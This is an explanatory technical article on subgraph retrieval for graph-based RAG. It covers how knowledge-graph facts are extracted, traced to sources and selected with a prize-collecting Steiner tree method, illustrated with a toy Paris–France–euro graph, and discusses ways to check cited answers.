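# Retrieving subgraphs to ground language model answers and check them against source data

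## Graphs, retrieval and what it means to check an answer

In subgraph retrieval, a program searches a graph of facts for a small connected piece relevant to a question and puts it into a language model's prompt. The model then writes an answer and can name the facts that support it, which a reader can inspect one at a time. The technique is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model reads outside material before it answers instead of relying only on its training. Most RAG systems supply passages of text. Building a graph takes more work than cutting documents into passages, so it is worthwhile only if it connects facts that are scattered across passages or makes answers easier to check.

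### Facts stored as a graph

A triple is a fact in three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. (Paris, capital of, France) is a triple. In a graph, Paris and France are nodes, drawn as dots, and "capital of" is an edge, drawn as an arrow from Paris to France. Another triple about France connects to the same France node. A graph whose nodes are entities and whose edges are named relations is called a knowledge graph. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) adopt a broad definition along these lines and acknowledge that it is still disputed. They trace the phrase back to at least 1972, though its present use dates from 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. Large public examples include Wikidata, which volunteers build, and DBpedia, which takes its facts from Wikipedia.

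Two features of this format matter when checking an answer. First, a missing edge may mean that a fact is false or only that nobody entered it. Second, an edge joins only two things, so a single fact can take several edges. The statement that Jeff Probst married Shelley Wright in 1996, for example, involves three things. Freebase, another large public graph, stores such facts by adding an artificial node that connects the parts (Lan, He and colleagues, 2021, *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering*).

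A textual graph is a graph whose nodes and edges have text attached. A knowledge graph is one example, and a description of a photograph can be another, with a node for an elephant, a node for some bushes, and an edge showing that the elephant is in the bushes.

### A question that needs two facts

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use this example: "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?" A toy graph of five directed edges is enough to answer it, and enough to get it wrong:

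- (Paris, capital of, France)
- (France, currency, Euro)
- (France, former currency, French franc)
- (Bern, capital of, Switzerland)
- (Switzerland, borders, France)

Answering this question takes two edges, (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, currency, Euro). This makes it a multi-hop question, meaning one that needs two or more linked facts. France links the two facts here, but the question never names it. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, call such a missing link a bridge entity. Their example asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, which requires first finding out that the person is Thom Yorke. HotpotQA contains about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues classified a sample of 100 by hand and found that 42 percent needed this kind of chain.

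Paris, by contrast, appears in both the question and the graph, so it is a seed entity, a node where retrieval starts. Matching the word to the right node is a separate task, because a larger graph would also contain Paris, Texas.

From the seed, the program tries to select a connected subgraph, which is a set of nodes and edges where a path of selected edges links every pair of nodes, regardless of the edges' direction. The edges (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, currency, Euro) form one. Adding (Bern, capital of, Switzerland) without the border edge would leave the selection in two separate pieces, one of them useless here. A connected subgraph can still lead to the wrong currency, as (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, former currency, French franc) do.

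### How passage retrieval can miss the link

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and current systems still follow a recognisably similar procedure. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A neural network turned each chunk into a text embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, and a companion network did the same for the question. The system then fetched the few chunks that scored highest against the question (five or ten in training), a step called passage retrieval, and passed them to a model that wrote the answer.

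Lewis and colleagues scored each pair by the dot product of the two vectors. Many systems use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the vectors:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates with no plain meaning, but this example uses three invented ones that measure how much a text concerns Paris, money and French industry. The running question concerns Paris and money equally, so its vector is (1, 1, 0).

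| Passage | Vector | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, the capital of France, and its history | (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 |
| The euro, its banknotes and the central bank in Frankfurt | (0, 1, 0) | 0.71 |
| French farming and aircraft, with a remark that France uses the euro | (0, 1, 2) | 0.32 |

A system that keeps the two top-ranked passages keeps the ones about Paris and the euro. Both are relevant, but neither connects France to the euro. The passage that does ranks last because most of it is about something else.

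Although these numbers are made up, the problem is real. *Multi-step Entity-centric Information Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2019) notes that the document holding the answer to a multi-hop question often shares very few words with the question. *Combining Lexical and Dense Retrieval for Computationally Efficient Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021) points out that the system may need to read one passage before it can search for the next. That suggests a remedy that needs no graph, in which the system reads the Paris passage, finds France in it, and searches again for the currency of France. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describe repeated retrieval as the simplest way to handle multi-step questions, though one that requires a full round of searching and writing each time. Sometimes the problem doesn't arise,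 because one sentence in the collection contains both facts.

In the graph, a shared node links the two triples. A program that starts at Paris reaches France in one step and the euro in two, even if the second fact is worded nothing like the question. But this wider reach can make retrieval less precise. If the program ignores the direction of the arrows, the whole toy graph lies within three steps of Paris: France at one; the euro, the franc and Switzerland at two; Bern at three. The franc is as near as the euro, so distance doesn't distinguish them. In a graph of millions of nodes, the neighbourhood grows exponentially with distance, as Lan and colleagues point out, so some method has to choose which edges to follow. No choice of edges will retrieve (France, currency, Euro) if nobody entered it in the graph.

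Tang and colleagues reasonably argue that an explicit structure is worth using only when the reasoning a task requires follows that structure and the structure adds something that similarity search cannot. This standard gets harder to meet as embedding models improve.

### Where the approach came from

Computer scientists built programs to answer questions from stored facts well before language models were used for the task. Early programs translated a question into a formal query, but only in narrow domains such as US geography. According to *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (2016), broad collections such as Freebase made it possible to move on to general questions. Lan and colleagues divide the later work into two families. Semantic parsing systems turn the question into a query and run it against the graph. Information retrieval systems extract a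 graph specific to the question and look for the answer inside it.

Retrieving a subgraph for each question is older than its use with large language models. Sun, Dhingra and colleagues (2018), in *Open Domain Question Answering Using Early Fusion of Knowledge Bases and Text*, used the terms "seed entities" and "question subgraph", and added sentences from Wikipedia to the graph alongside the triples. *Subgraph Retrieval Enhanced Model for Multi-hop Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2022) grew a subgraph from each seed and merged the subgraphs where they met. For a question about Canadian winners of the Turing Award, this method would keep only what could be reached from both Canada and the award. Sun and colleagues' network, however, labelled nodes as answers or non-answers rather than writing prose.

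Lewis and colleagues had meanwhile shown how to generate text from retrieved material. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, combined the two lines of work in a system that replies in text and highlights the relevant part of the graph. Bonifati, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, list PostgreSQL, Neo4j and Databricks among the database systems that now support graph-based RAG. Of the 27 methods they classify, ten return subgraphs, alone or with other material. Others return paths, text chunks or whole communities of nodes, so a method called "graph-based" may not show the reader any triples.

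### Four ways to check a cited answer

Suppose the program gives the model a retrieved subgraph made up of the three edges that begin at Paris or France. The model answers "Euro" and names two of those edges as its cited evidence. Someone who doubts the answer can ask four different questions.

The existence check tests whether each cited node and edge is in the graph. Suppose the model answers "Euro" and cites (Paris, currency, Euro). The graph contains both Paris and the euro, but no currency edge between them, so the citation is made up even though the answer is correct. A program can catch this by looking up the edge. Existence is therefore the easiest thing to check, but it is also the easiest to mistake for proof of the answer.

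Suppose the model now answers "French franc" and cites (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, former currency, French franc). Both edges exist, but the question asks about the currency France uses now. The answer therefore fails the support check, which tests whether the cited edges together establish the answer to the question asked. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) sorts evidence into supportive, partially supportive, contradictory and irrelevant. For the answer "Euro", the Paris edge alone would be partially supportive and the Bern edge would be irrelevant. Lookup can't make these judgments, because the checker has to work out what the question means.

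The correct pair of edges can pass both checks even if the source cited for one of them doesn't support it. Suppose a program built the graph from newspaper articles, and the article on file for (France, currency, Euro) is about Germany's adoption of the euro and never mentions France. The program attached the fact to the wrong country. The edge exists, supports the answer and is even true, but the article doesn't state it. The source check compares each cited edge with the document or record it came from. It depends on provenance, the notes that record who asserted a statement, from what source, when and how. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) stresses that these notes need verifying too, and that large graphs hold too many of them for people to verify by hand. An edge can also pass the source check and still be false, if it faithfully copies a mistaken article.

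A model can also cite correct evidence without using it. If it learned in training that France uses the euro, it could cite the right two edges, both supported by their sources, even though it would have given the same answer without the graph. The answer alone doesn't show whether this happened. In 2020, Lewis and colleagues tested a system on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and it answered correctly in 11.8 percent of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. A use test checks whether the evidence mattered by changing it and asking again. If we delete (France, currency, Euro) from what the model receives and it still answers "Euro", its answer did not depend on that edge. GRACE makes such changes systematically, and *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) removes the entities a model cited and compares the effect with that of removing the same number of uncited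 entities.

Most of the evidence that models cite things they did not use comes from work on text. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful when the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. They call the usual failure post-rationalization, in which the model answers from memory and then attaches a document that seems to fit. Up to 57 percent of citations in their experiment were unfaithful.

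Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with tighter controls. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence the model had written into a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited, then ran the question again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger, but after the change it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The citation moved to the altered passage about one time in seven on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, about one in eleven on another, and only 2.9 percent of the time on a set drawn from the web. These rates differ from 57 percent partly because the models and counting rules were different, so none of these figures is a general rate for RAG, let alone for graphs.

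Wallat and colleagues' conditions correspond to existence, support and use. They need no separate source condition because a cited passage is itself the source. A triple is only a record of what a source says, so if a graph system skips the source check, its readers have to trust the person or program that recorded the triple.

Passing the use test does not make up for failing an earlier check. The model that answered "French franc" may well stop giving that answer if we delete the edge about the former currency. That would show that the model used the edge, but the edge is evidence for a different question.

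## Obtaining a graph whose facts can be traced to their source

The source check is possible only if the graph's builders recorded where each triple came from. What they need to record depends on whether they reuse an existing database or knowledge graph, or have a language model extract triples from documents.

### Database records and sentences

In an existing database, the source data is a record, such as the row for France in a table of countries. A program can produce (France, currency, Euro) by copying one field of that row, so checking the fact against its source only requires comparing two values. It helps if the record has a permanent identifier. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) describes a graph covering 167,050 filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, each with its own accession number. In 60 attempts at answering questions, every answer from the graph system had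 a filing to cite. Two systems without the graph, one searching text by similarity and the other writing database queries, together gave 22 correct answers with no filing to cite. An accession number identifies an entire filing, though, so the reader still has to find the relevant line.

Facts in a graph that someone else built may be traceable only as far as the record. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) is a framework for measuring the quality of graphs and of the retrieval that uses them, but most of its extraction measures are unavailable if the graph comes without its source text. It then uses link prediction instead, which hides one end of a known triple and scores how highly a model ranks the right entity. This can reveal that facts are missing, but it can't trace existing facts to their source.

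When a graph comes from documents, the source data is a sentence or passage that a model has to interpret. For example, the sentence "France, whose capital is Paris, replaced the franc with the euro in 2002" supports three edges of the toy graph: (Paris, capital of, France), (France, currency, Euro) and (France, former currency, French franc). The word "currency" doesn't appear in the sentence, so checking the edges against it requires reading comprehension.

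### From documents to triples

TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues describe a typical extraction pipeline. A program splits each document into sections, paragraphs and sentences, and a model extracts triples from one sentence at a time. The model is instructed to break compound statements into separate triples and to keep adverbs, negations and words such as "may" in the relation, so that "may cause" doesn't become "causes". The program stores each triple with its source sentence and that sentence's position in the document.

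Extracting triples one sentence at a time gives each triple an exact location, but it can miss facts that span sentences. If one sentence introduces France and the next begins "The country adopted the euro", the second sentence alone doesn't identify the country. *Dissecting GraphRAG* (Nishida, Munne and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for relations between entities anywhere in the same document. This can recover such facts, but it makes the words that support them harder to identify.

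Their procedure first finds names in the text and assigns each a type, such as chemical or disease. It then links each name to an entry in a reference database, MeSH for medical terms and DBpedia for general ones. One model shortlists likely entries, and another picks the best match. Names linked to the same entry become a single node, so "aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" would share one. Finally, a model decides which relations hold between the entities.

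If no suitable reference database exists, the program has to judge from spelling, embeddings or context which names mean the same thing. In *LLM-Assisted Ontology Engineering and Construction of a French Legal Knowledge Graph* (2026), similar merging removed many duplicate entities and relation names while preserving the extracted statements. *GTA-RAG* (2026) more cautiously keeps both nodes and joins them with a "synonymy" edge, which a search can cross and a developer can delete if the match turns out to be wrong. *Hidden relationships in a document-derived property graph* (2026) notes that merging has to continue as long as the collection grows, because new documents bring new aliases.

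### Fixed schemas and open extraction

Developers also have to decide which relations the model may use. A schema, which many papers call an ontology, lists the permitted entity types and relations, and the types that each relation can join. If "capital of" must link a city to a country, in that order, a program can reject (France, capital of, Paris). It would still accept the false statement (Bern, capital of, France), because Bern is a city and France is a country.

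Open extraction has no such list, so it can capture facts that nobody planned for, but the same relation may appear as "currency" in one triple, "uses" in another and "adopted as legal tender" in a third. Entity names vary too. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) omits one method's usual first step, matching entities in the question to nodes, because its openly extracted graph did not guarantee a match.

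Supplying a schema doesn't ensure that the model follows it. The French legal project put the permitted relations in the prompt but ran no program to enforce them. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) reports better extraction, especially of relations, when the prompt defines each type and relation instead of only naming it. An existing schema may also lack concepts that a new collection needs. *Youtu-GraphRAG* (2025) therefore starts with a small schema, lets the model propose additions, and accepts those above a confidence threshold. *AutoSchemaKG* (2025) derives the schema automatically and produced graphs with more than 900 million nodes and 5.9 billion edges, too many to review by hand.

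Whether to restrict the schema depends partly on the texts. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) compared a schema limited to causal relations with broader extraction of entities and relations. On medical texts, the restricted graphs were 3 to 20 times smaller and supported answers of similar quality, and an expert could realistically audit them. The broader graphs did better on literary narrative, which contains little of the causal structure the schema was designed to capture.

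These comparisons don't show whether a retriever built for one kind of graph can work on the other. *ArcRAG* (Pasquali, 2026) tested this with two graphs built from each of three question-answering collections, MuSiQue, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. One graph had typed nodes, a closed set of relations and links to sources, while the other had untyped nodes and free-text relations. The retriever used the same settings on both. For each question, it looks up the node labels, relation names and properties reachable from the entities named in the question. It then plans a route and writes it as a query in Cypher, a graph query language, repairing the query if it fails.

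The retriever was effective on both kinds of graph, although its accuracy depended on how Pasquali had built them. The two graphs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether types, relation names or something else caused the difference in accuracy. It does suggest that developers can choose a schema that makes checking easier without designing a new retriever. They also don't need a schema to keep source links, since TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues' pipeline stores them with or without one.

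### Errors that enter with the triples

Suppose a model reads "Switzerland, which borders France, has kept its franc" and extracts (France, currency, Swiss franc). Only the source check can catch this misreading, as with the euro edge taken from an article about Germany, but here an answer based on the edge would also be wrong.

Lost qualifiers are harder to spot. A 1995 article might say, correctly, that the currency of France is the franc. If the model extracts (France, currency, French franc) without the date, the triple still matches the sentence, and a checker who compares only those two will pass it. The same thing happens when "lowers blood pressure in adults" is shortened to "lowers blood pressure". If the graph also contains (France, currency, euro), the conflict may reveal the error. OntoGraphRAG, the system in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), flags contradictions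 while building the graph when it has a schema.

Merging can fail in two ways, one of which is to leave a single entity split across separate nodes. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Did the director of Inception also direct Interstellar?" In their invented example, one film is connected to "Christopher Nolan" and the other to "Chris Nolan". Retrieval finds both films but no path between them, so the system may fail to answer even though both facts are in the graph.

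The opposite mistake, merging two different entities, creates paths that shouldn't exist. If a program merges Paris, France, with Paris, Texas, one node will have both (Paris, capital of, France) and (Paris, located in, Texas). A model could combine them and place the French capital in Texas. Each edge matches the sentence it came from, so checking edges one at a time won't reveal the problem unless the checker also confirms which Paris each sentence means. A wrong merge is therefore more dangerous than a split, which tends to leave a visible gap.

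Facts also go stale. A curated graph last updated in 2001 would still give the franc as the currency of France, and that edge would match its database record, so only a newer source would reveal the error. In an extracted graph, a triple can become stale when someone revises the document after extraction. None of TRIAGE's measures checks the age of a fact. The framework offers only an indirect warning, by comparing how well the graph supports answers generated with and without the retrieved triples. If the difference shrinks across many similar questions, the facts may be stale, or they may be irrelevant.

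### How often extraction goes wrong

Nishida and colleagues compared the facts that models extracted from two collections with the collections' annotations. CDR consists of medical abstracts annotated for chemicals that induce diseases, and Linked-DocRED consists of Wikipedia articles annotated for many kinds of relation. They tested small models trained on each collection against GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model that they prompted with three examples. Relation precision is the share of extracted relations that were in the annotations, and relation recall is the share of annotated relations that the method extracted.

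| Collection and method | Names linked to the right entry | Relation precision | Relation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDR, trained models | 90.7% | 66.0% | 70.2% |
| CDR, GPT-4o-mini | 89.5% | 38.2% | 90.2% |
| Linked-DocRED, trained models | 85.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| Linked-DocRED, GPT-4o-mini | 87.5% | 10.8% | 18.7% |

Even with the trained models, about a third of the extracted relations did not match the annotations. Some of these may be true facts that the annotators missed, a problem that Nishida and colleagues acknowledge when they score answers. GPT-4o-mini could also produce relation types outside the annotators' list, which may explain part of its very low precision on Wikipedia. The real error rates are probably lower than those in the table.

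Errors compound when an answer needs several edges. If 66 percent of edges are right and the errors are independent, both edges in a two-edge chain will be right only 44 percent of the time (0.66 × 0.66). When Nishida and colleagues replaced the human annotators' triples with GPT-4o-mini's and kept the rest of their best system fixed, the share of correct answers that the system found fell from 56.7 to 28.0 percent on the medical questions and from 26.7 to 21.1 percent on the Wikipedia ones.

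Newer models can do much better. In *Selective Reception* (2026), a study of commentaries on the medieval scholar Nachmanides, four models extracted graphs from 12 passages that the researchers had not used to develop their schema. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Refining the schema raised the score of GPT-4o, the weakest model, by 0.08 and that of Claude Opus 4.6 by only 0.02, but lowered the scores of the two open-weight models. Twelve passages is a small sample, and the texts and scoring differ too much from Nishida and colleagues' for a direct comparison.

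In *GraphRAGProv*, El Amrani and Galárraga (2026) examined 400 question-answering cases and found extraction errors even where the answers were correct.

### Measuring quality without reference answers

Most developers have no human annotations for their own documents, so TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues propose measures that developers can compute without annotations at three stages.

During extraction, the main measure is a confidence score for each triple. A language model writes text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each. For a triple of n tokens with probabilities P₁ to Pₙ, the score is their geometric mean:

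confidence = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/n)

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 0.71. A model can be confident and wrong, so the framework also measures how far repeated runs agree. If two runs each produce eight triples and have six in common, they contain ten different triples, and the agreement is 6/10. Other measures record the share of passages that yield at least one confident triple and the share of triples that come from two or more documents. These measures can still miss errors, since a model can repeat the same mistake and two newspapers can copy the same false report.

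Once the graph is complete, the framework checks for duplicate triples and for "dead nodes", which have at most one edge. Many dead nodes may mean that merging failed, but a correct graph can also have many. In the toy graph, four of the six nodes (Paris, Bern, the euro and the French franc) are dead although nothing is wrong. The measure is therefore more useful for noticing a change than for judging a graph on its own.

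Before the model writes anything, the framework can check whether the entities named in the question are in the graph, whether retrieval found them, and whether a path connects them in the retrieved subgraph. In the Nolan example, the first two checks pass and the third fails, which suggests a failed merge. But the checks can't distinguish a correct path from a false one, so a false path through the merged Paris node would pass.

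TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues tested only this last stage. They ran 96 artificial questions through five retrieval methods, giving 480 results. When retrieval found every entity named in the question, the subgraph contained the expected answer entities 98.4 percent of the time. When it found fewer than half, the subgraph contained them 44.3 percent of the time. The share of correct answers fell much less, from 91.4 to 77.1 percent, apparently because the model often answered from memory. The results support checking retrieval separately from the answer, but they don't show that the extraction measures can find bad triples.

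### What to store with each triple

Later checks depend on details that are easy to save during construction and hard to reconstruct afterwards. For (France, currency, Euro), a useful record might look like this:

| Field | Invented example | Why a checker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Document identifier | doc-0417 | Finds the document even if its title or address changes |
| Document version | Revision 3 | Shows the text as it was when the model read it |
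| Text location | Characters 1,204–1,275 | Leads to the exact words |
| Extraction date and model | 4 May 2026, model name and version | Shows which triples to extract again after a revision or a model change |
| Names as written | "France", "the euro" | Lets someone undo a wrong merge |
| Review status | Not reviewed | Separates a model's output from a fact that a person has approved |

The graph needs to store the source document's version along with each fact's location, because adding a sentence near the top of a document shifts every character position below it. For a fact from a database, the equivalent details are the record's identifier, the field, and the date of the copy.

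Retrieval should return each fact with its review status. In *TASCopilot* (2026), which describes an assistant for neutron-scattering experiments, each retrieved path includes its review status. The model can search for facts and request sources but can't approve a scientific claim.

A triple may need several source records. If two articles state the same fact, merging the duplicates can discard one of the source locations, and then a reader can't see that the articles agree. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its graph does not keep every original mention of every relation. Other edges have no source sentence because a program inferred them from the rest of the graph. *Hidden relationships in a document-derived property graph* distinguishes these edges from extracted ones. A checker also needs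 to know which edges or calculations produced each inferred edge.

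## Selecting a connected subgraph by weighing relevance against size

A program that follows every edge outward from Paris retrieves too much, and one that keeps only the nodes whose text resembles the question may miss France. To address both problems, G-Retriever (He et al., 2024) gives points to the nodes and edges that best match the question, subtracts a fixed penalty for each edge it includes, and searches for the connected subgraph with the highest total. Later systems set the penalties differently or trim the result, but some still begin with this calculation.

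### Prizes and edge costs

G-Retriever first embeds the text of every node and edge. It then embeds the question in the same way, ranks the nodes and edges separately by cosine similarity to the question, and takes the top k of each. The text of an edge is only the name of its relation, so the edges in (France, currency, Euro) and (Switzerland, currency, Swiss franc) would match the question equally well, and edge similarity alone cannot determine which country's currency is relevant.

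Each node in the top k receives a "prize" that depends on its rank i:

prize(n) = k − i if n is in the top k, and 0 otherwise

Edges receive prizes in the same way. He et al. describe the prizes as running from k down to 1, which the formula gives only if the ranks start at zero. If they start at one, the last item in the top k gets a prize of 0, the same as an item outside the top k. This matters when k is 3, the setting they used for nodes in their Freebase experiments. Ranking also loses some information, because a node that barely beats the next one gets the same one-point lead as a node that is far ahead.

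The program then looks for the connected subgraph S that maximises

total(S) = (sum of node prizes) + (sum of edge prizes) − C × (number of edges)

where C is the cost per edge, which the developer sets. This is a form of the prize-collecting Steiner tree problem. An ordinary Steiner tree is the cheapest set of edges that connects a list of required nodes, passing through other nodes where that helps. The prize-collecting version has no required nodes. Leaving a node out only means giving up its prize, so the program can abandon one that is too expensive to reach.

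### The toy graph at three edge costs

Suppose k is 4 and the question is about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. In this invented ranking, the best-matching nodes are Paris, the euro, Bern and the French franc, in that order, so their prizes are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Bern ranks above the franc because the question mentions a capital. France and Switzerland have no prize, and for now the edges have none either.

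| Subgraph | Prizes | Edges | Total at C = 0.5 | Total at C = 1.25 | Total at C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris alone | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Paris, France, Euro | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Paris, France, Euro, French franc | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 4.25 | 2 |
| The whole graph | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 0 |

At an edge cost of 0.5, each edge subtracts so little that the whole graph has the highest total, 7.5. At 2, Paris alone has the highest total, 4, and the model would receive no facts. At 1.25, the subgraph that answers the question has the highest total, 4.5. It includes France, which has no prize, because the two edges through France subtract 2.5 and the euro adds 3. A program that took only the four best-matching nodes would return Paris, the euro, Bern and the franc, with no edges between them.

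Any edge cost between 1 and 1.5 yields the right subgraph here. Below 1, the franc's prize exceeds the cost of the edge leading to it, so the subgraph includes the franc. Above 1.5, the two edges to the euro cost more than the euro's prize, so the subgraph leaves it out. In real graphs, no interval suits every question, so developers choose one value that works reasonably well on average. He and colleagues used 0.5 for Freebase questions and 1 for descriptions of photographs. At 0.5, a node with a prize of 3 justifies adding up to five edges that have no prize of their own. Raising k increases the top prizes, which justifies longer detours unless the developer also raises the edge cost.

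The result still depends on the ranking. If the franc had ranked second and the euro fourth, then at a cost of 1.25 the subgraph with the wrong currency would have scored highest, again with 4.5.

### When an edge is worth more than it costs

Prizes on edges can help with this problem because a relation called "currency" should match the question better than one called "former currency". However, standard algorithms for the prize-collecting problem accept prizes only on nodes, so edge prizes need special treatment.

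If an edge's prize is smaller than its cost, the program subtracts the prize from the cost, so an edge with a cost of 1.25 and a prize of 0.5 ends up with a cost of 0.75. If the prize is larger, subtraction would give a negative cost, which the algorithm doesn't allow, so He and colleagues replace the edge with a "virtual node". Two zero-cost edges connect this node to the ends of the original edge, and its prize is the original prize minus the original cost.

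Suppose the edge (France, currency, Euro) has a prize of 2 and edges cost 1.25. The program removes the edge and inserts a virtual node with a prize of 0.75 between France and the euro. The subgraph of Paris, France and the euro now has 7 points from its ordinary nodes and 0.75 from the virtual node, and pays 1.25 for the edge from Paris to France:

7 + 0.75 − 1.25 = 6.5

The original formula gives the same total, 7 + 2 − 2.5. Once the program finds a solution, it turns the virtual node back into the currency edge.

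In the Freebase experiments, each edge cost 0.5 and, according to the paper, the top five edges had prizes from 5 down to 1. Every edge prize therefore exceeded the edge's cost, so virtual nodes were common. The selected subgraph also doesn't have to be a tree, despite the name of the problem, because an edge whose prize exceeds its cost raises the total even if it closes a loop between nodes already selected.

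Finding the best subgraph is easy in the toy graph because it has only 30 connected subgraphs to compare. That number grows exponentially with the size of the graph, and no known fast method finds the best one in every case. G-Retriever uses an approximate algorithm, published by Hegde, Indyk and Schmidt in 2015, whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the graph. The subgraph it returns may have a total somewhat below the best possible. When a needed fact is missing, the cause may therefore be the ranking, the edge cost or the approximation.

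### What the selection achieved

He et al. tested the method on WebQSP, a set of 4,737 questions about facts in Freebase. Each question came with its own graph of the facts within two steps of the entities it names, so much of Freebase had been excluded before selection began. These graphs averaged 1,371 nodes and 100,627 tokens when written out as text. Selection reduced the averages to 18 nodes and 610 tokens, and cut each pass through the training data from 18.7 minutes to 6.2.

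Retrieval also improved the answers. With Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, the first answer given was correct for 70.49 percent of questions (a measure called Hit@1), compared with 63.84 percent without retrieval. But He and colleagues limited the text input to 512 tokens, so the system without retrieval could have read only a tiny part of a typical graph. This compares a good selection with a mostly truncated list, and does not show how much selection would help a current model that can read all 100,000 tokens.

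Another of their results suggests that length wasn't the only problem, and that giving a model irrelevant facts can be worse than giving it none. Llama 2, with no extra training, answered 61.16 percent of the questions correctly from memory, but only 41.06 percent with the text of the unselected graph added.

These results show that selecting part of the graph helps, but they don't show whether requiring the selection to be connected helps. A comparison with a method that picks triples one at a time tests that better. He and colleagues report that their subgraphs contained the correct answer 70.49 percent of the time, against 60.81 percent for the triples most similar to the question. The first figure is identical to the system's Hit@1 score. Since the two measure different things, the match may be a coincidence or a copying error, and the advantage of about ten points needs confirmation.

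*Align-GRAG* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller advantage. It compared subgraphs selected by the Steiner-tree method for WebQSP questions with separate triples selected by BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. A model with no training for the task answered 45.0 percent of the questions correctly with the subgraphs and 43.9 percent with the triples. Both selections were about 2,570 tokens long, four times the length of G-Retriever's. Connecting the triples may matter more when the selection is short, since a longer list of separate triples is more likely to include the linking fact by chance.

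The choice of k made little difference. When He and colleagues raised k from 3 to 5, 10 and 20, Hit@1 went from 69.8 to 70.6, 72.5 and 70.4 percent. Their main result varied by about 1.2 points between repeated runs, so only the peak at 10 stands out, and only slightly.

### Where the best-scoring connection misleads

Because every edge costs the same, the program favors short connections over meaningful ones. Suppose the toy graph also contains the edge (Paris, metro fares in, Euro). With an edge cost of 1.25 and no prizes on edges, connecting Paris and the euro through this edge scores 5.75, compared with 4.5 for the route through France. The model would receive only the fact about metro fares. It would probably still answer "Euro" correctly, but the answer would fail the support check because that fact doesn't establish which currency the country uses.

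Edge prizes can fix this case. If the currency edge has a prize of 2 and the "capital of" edge a prize of 1, the route through France scores 7.5, while the best subgraph that includes the metro edge scores 6.5. But this fix depends on the relation names resembling the question, and names in an openly extracted graph may not resemble it.

A more serious weakness is that the method can miss an answer that has no prize. A node without a prize can enter the subgraph as a link between other nodes, as France did, but at the end of a branch it only adds cost. The euro was easy to include because "euro" resembles "currency". For a question such as "Who wrote this novel?", the author's name may not resemble the question at all. If we set the euro's prize to 0 but keep the prize of 2 on the currency edge, the route from Paris through France to the euro scores 3.5 at a cost of 1.25 per edge. Paris alone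 scores 4, so the program selects only Paris and misses the answer two edges away.

*AGRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of the same weakness. The question is which structures are at risk from kidney cancer and may contribute to its spread, and the answer is blood vessels. The triples that best match the question are (Kidney, Work, Kidney cancer) and (Kidney, Spread, Tumors). They share the kidney node, so an ordinary Steiner tree is complete once it contains both. A model given this tree would probably answer "Tumors". The graph contains the blood vessels, but they lie just outside the tree because they aren't needed to connect the matched triples.

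The prize-collecting version can also drop part of a question, as it dropped the currency when each edge had a cost of 2. A related method, the group Steiner tree, prevents this by requiring at least one matching node for each entity in the question. Its basic form selects the connection with the lowest total edge cost, regardless of how well each node matches. Some versions add node weights to account for both, but they still can't include an answer unless it matches something in the question or lies on a path between nodes that do.

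### Growing the tree past the matched facts

AGRAG, the system that Wang and colleagues built, changes the edge costs and then extends the tree. It embeds each triple as a whole, including the names of the entities, and sets the cost of its edge from the cosine similarity to the question:

cost = (1 − similarity) / 2

Suppose each of the two useful edges in the toy graph has a similarity of 0.8 and a cost of 0.1, while the metro edge has a similarity of 0.4 and a cost of 0.3. The route through France would cost 0.2 in total, less than the metro shortcut's 0.3, so the longer, more relevant route would be selected.

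AGRAG also gives each node an influence score using personalised PageRank, which is based on a random walk through the graph. The walk starts at the nodes of the triples that match the question. At each step, it is equally likely to follow a random edge or jump back to one of the starting nodes. The more often the walk visits a node, the higher its score, so the blood vessels can score well even if their text has nothing in common with the question.

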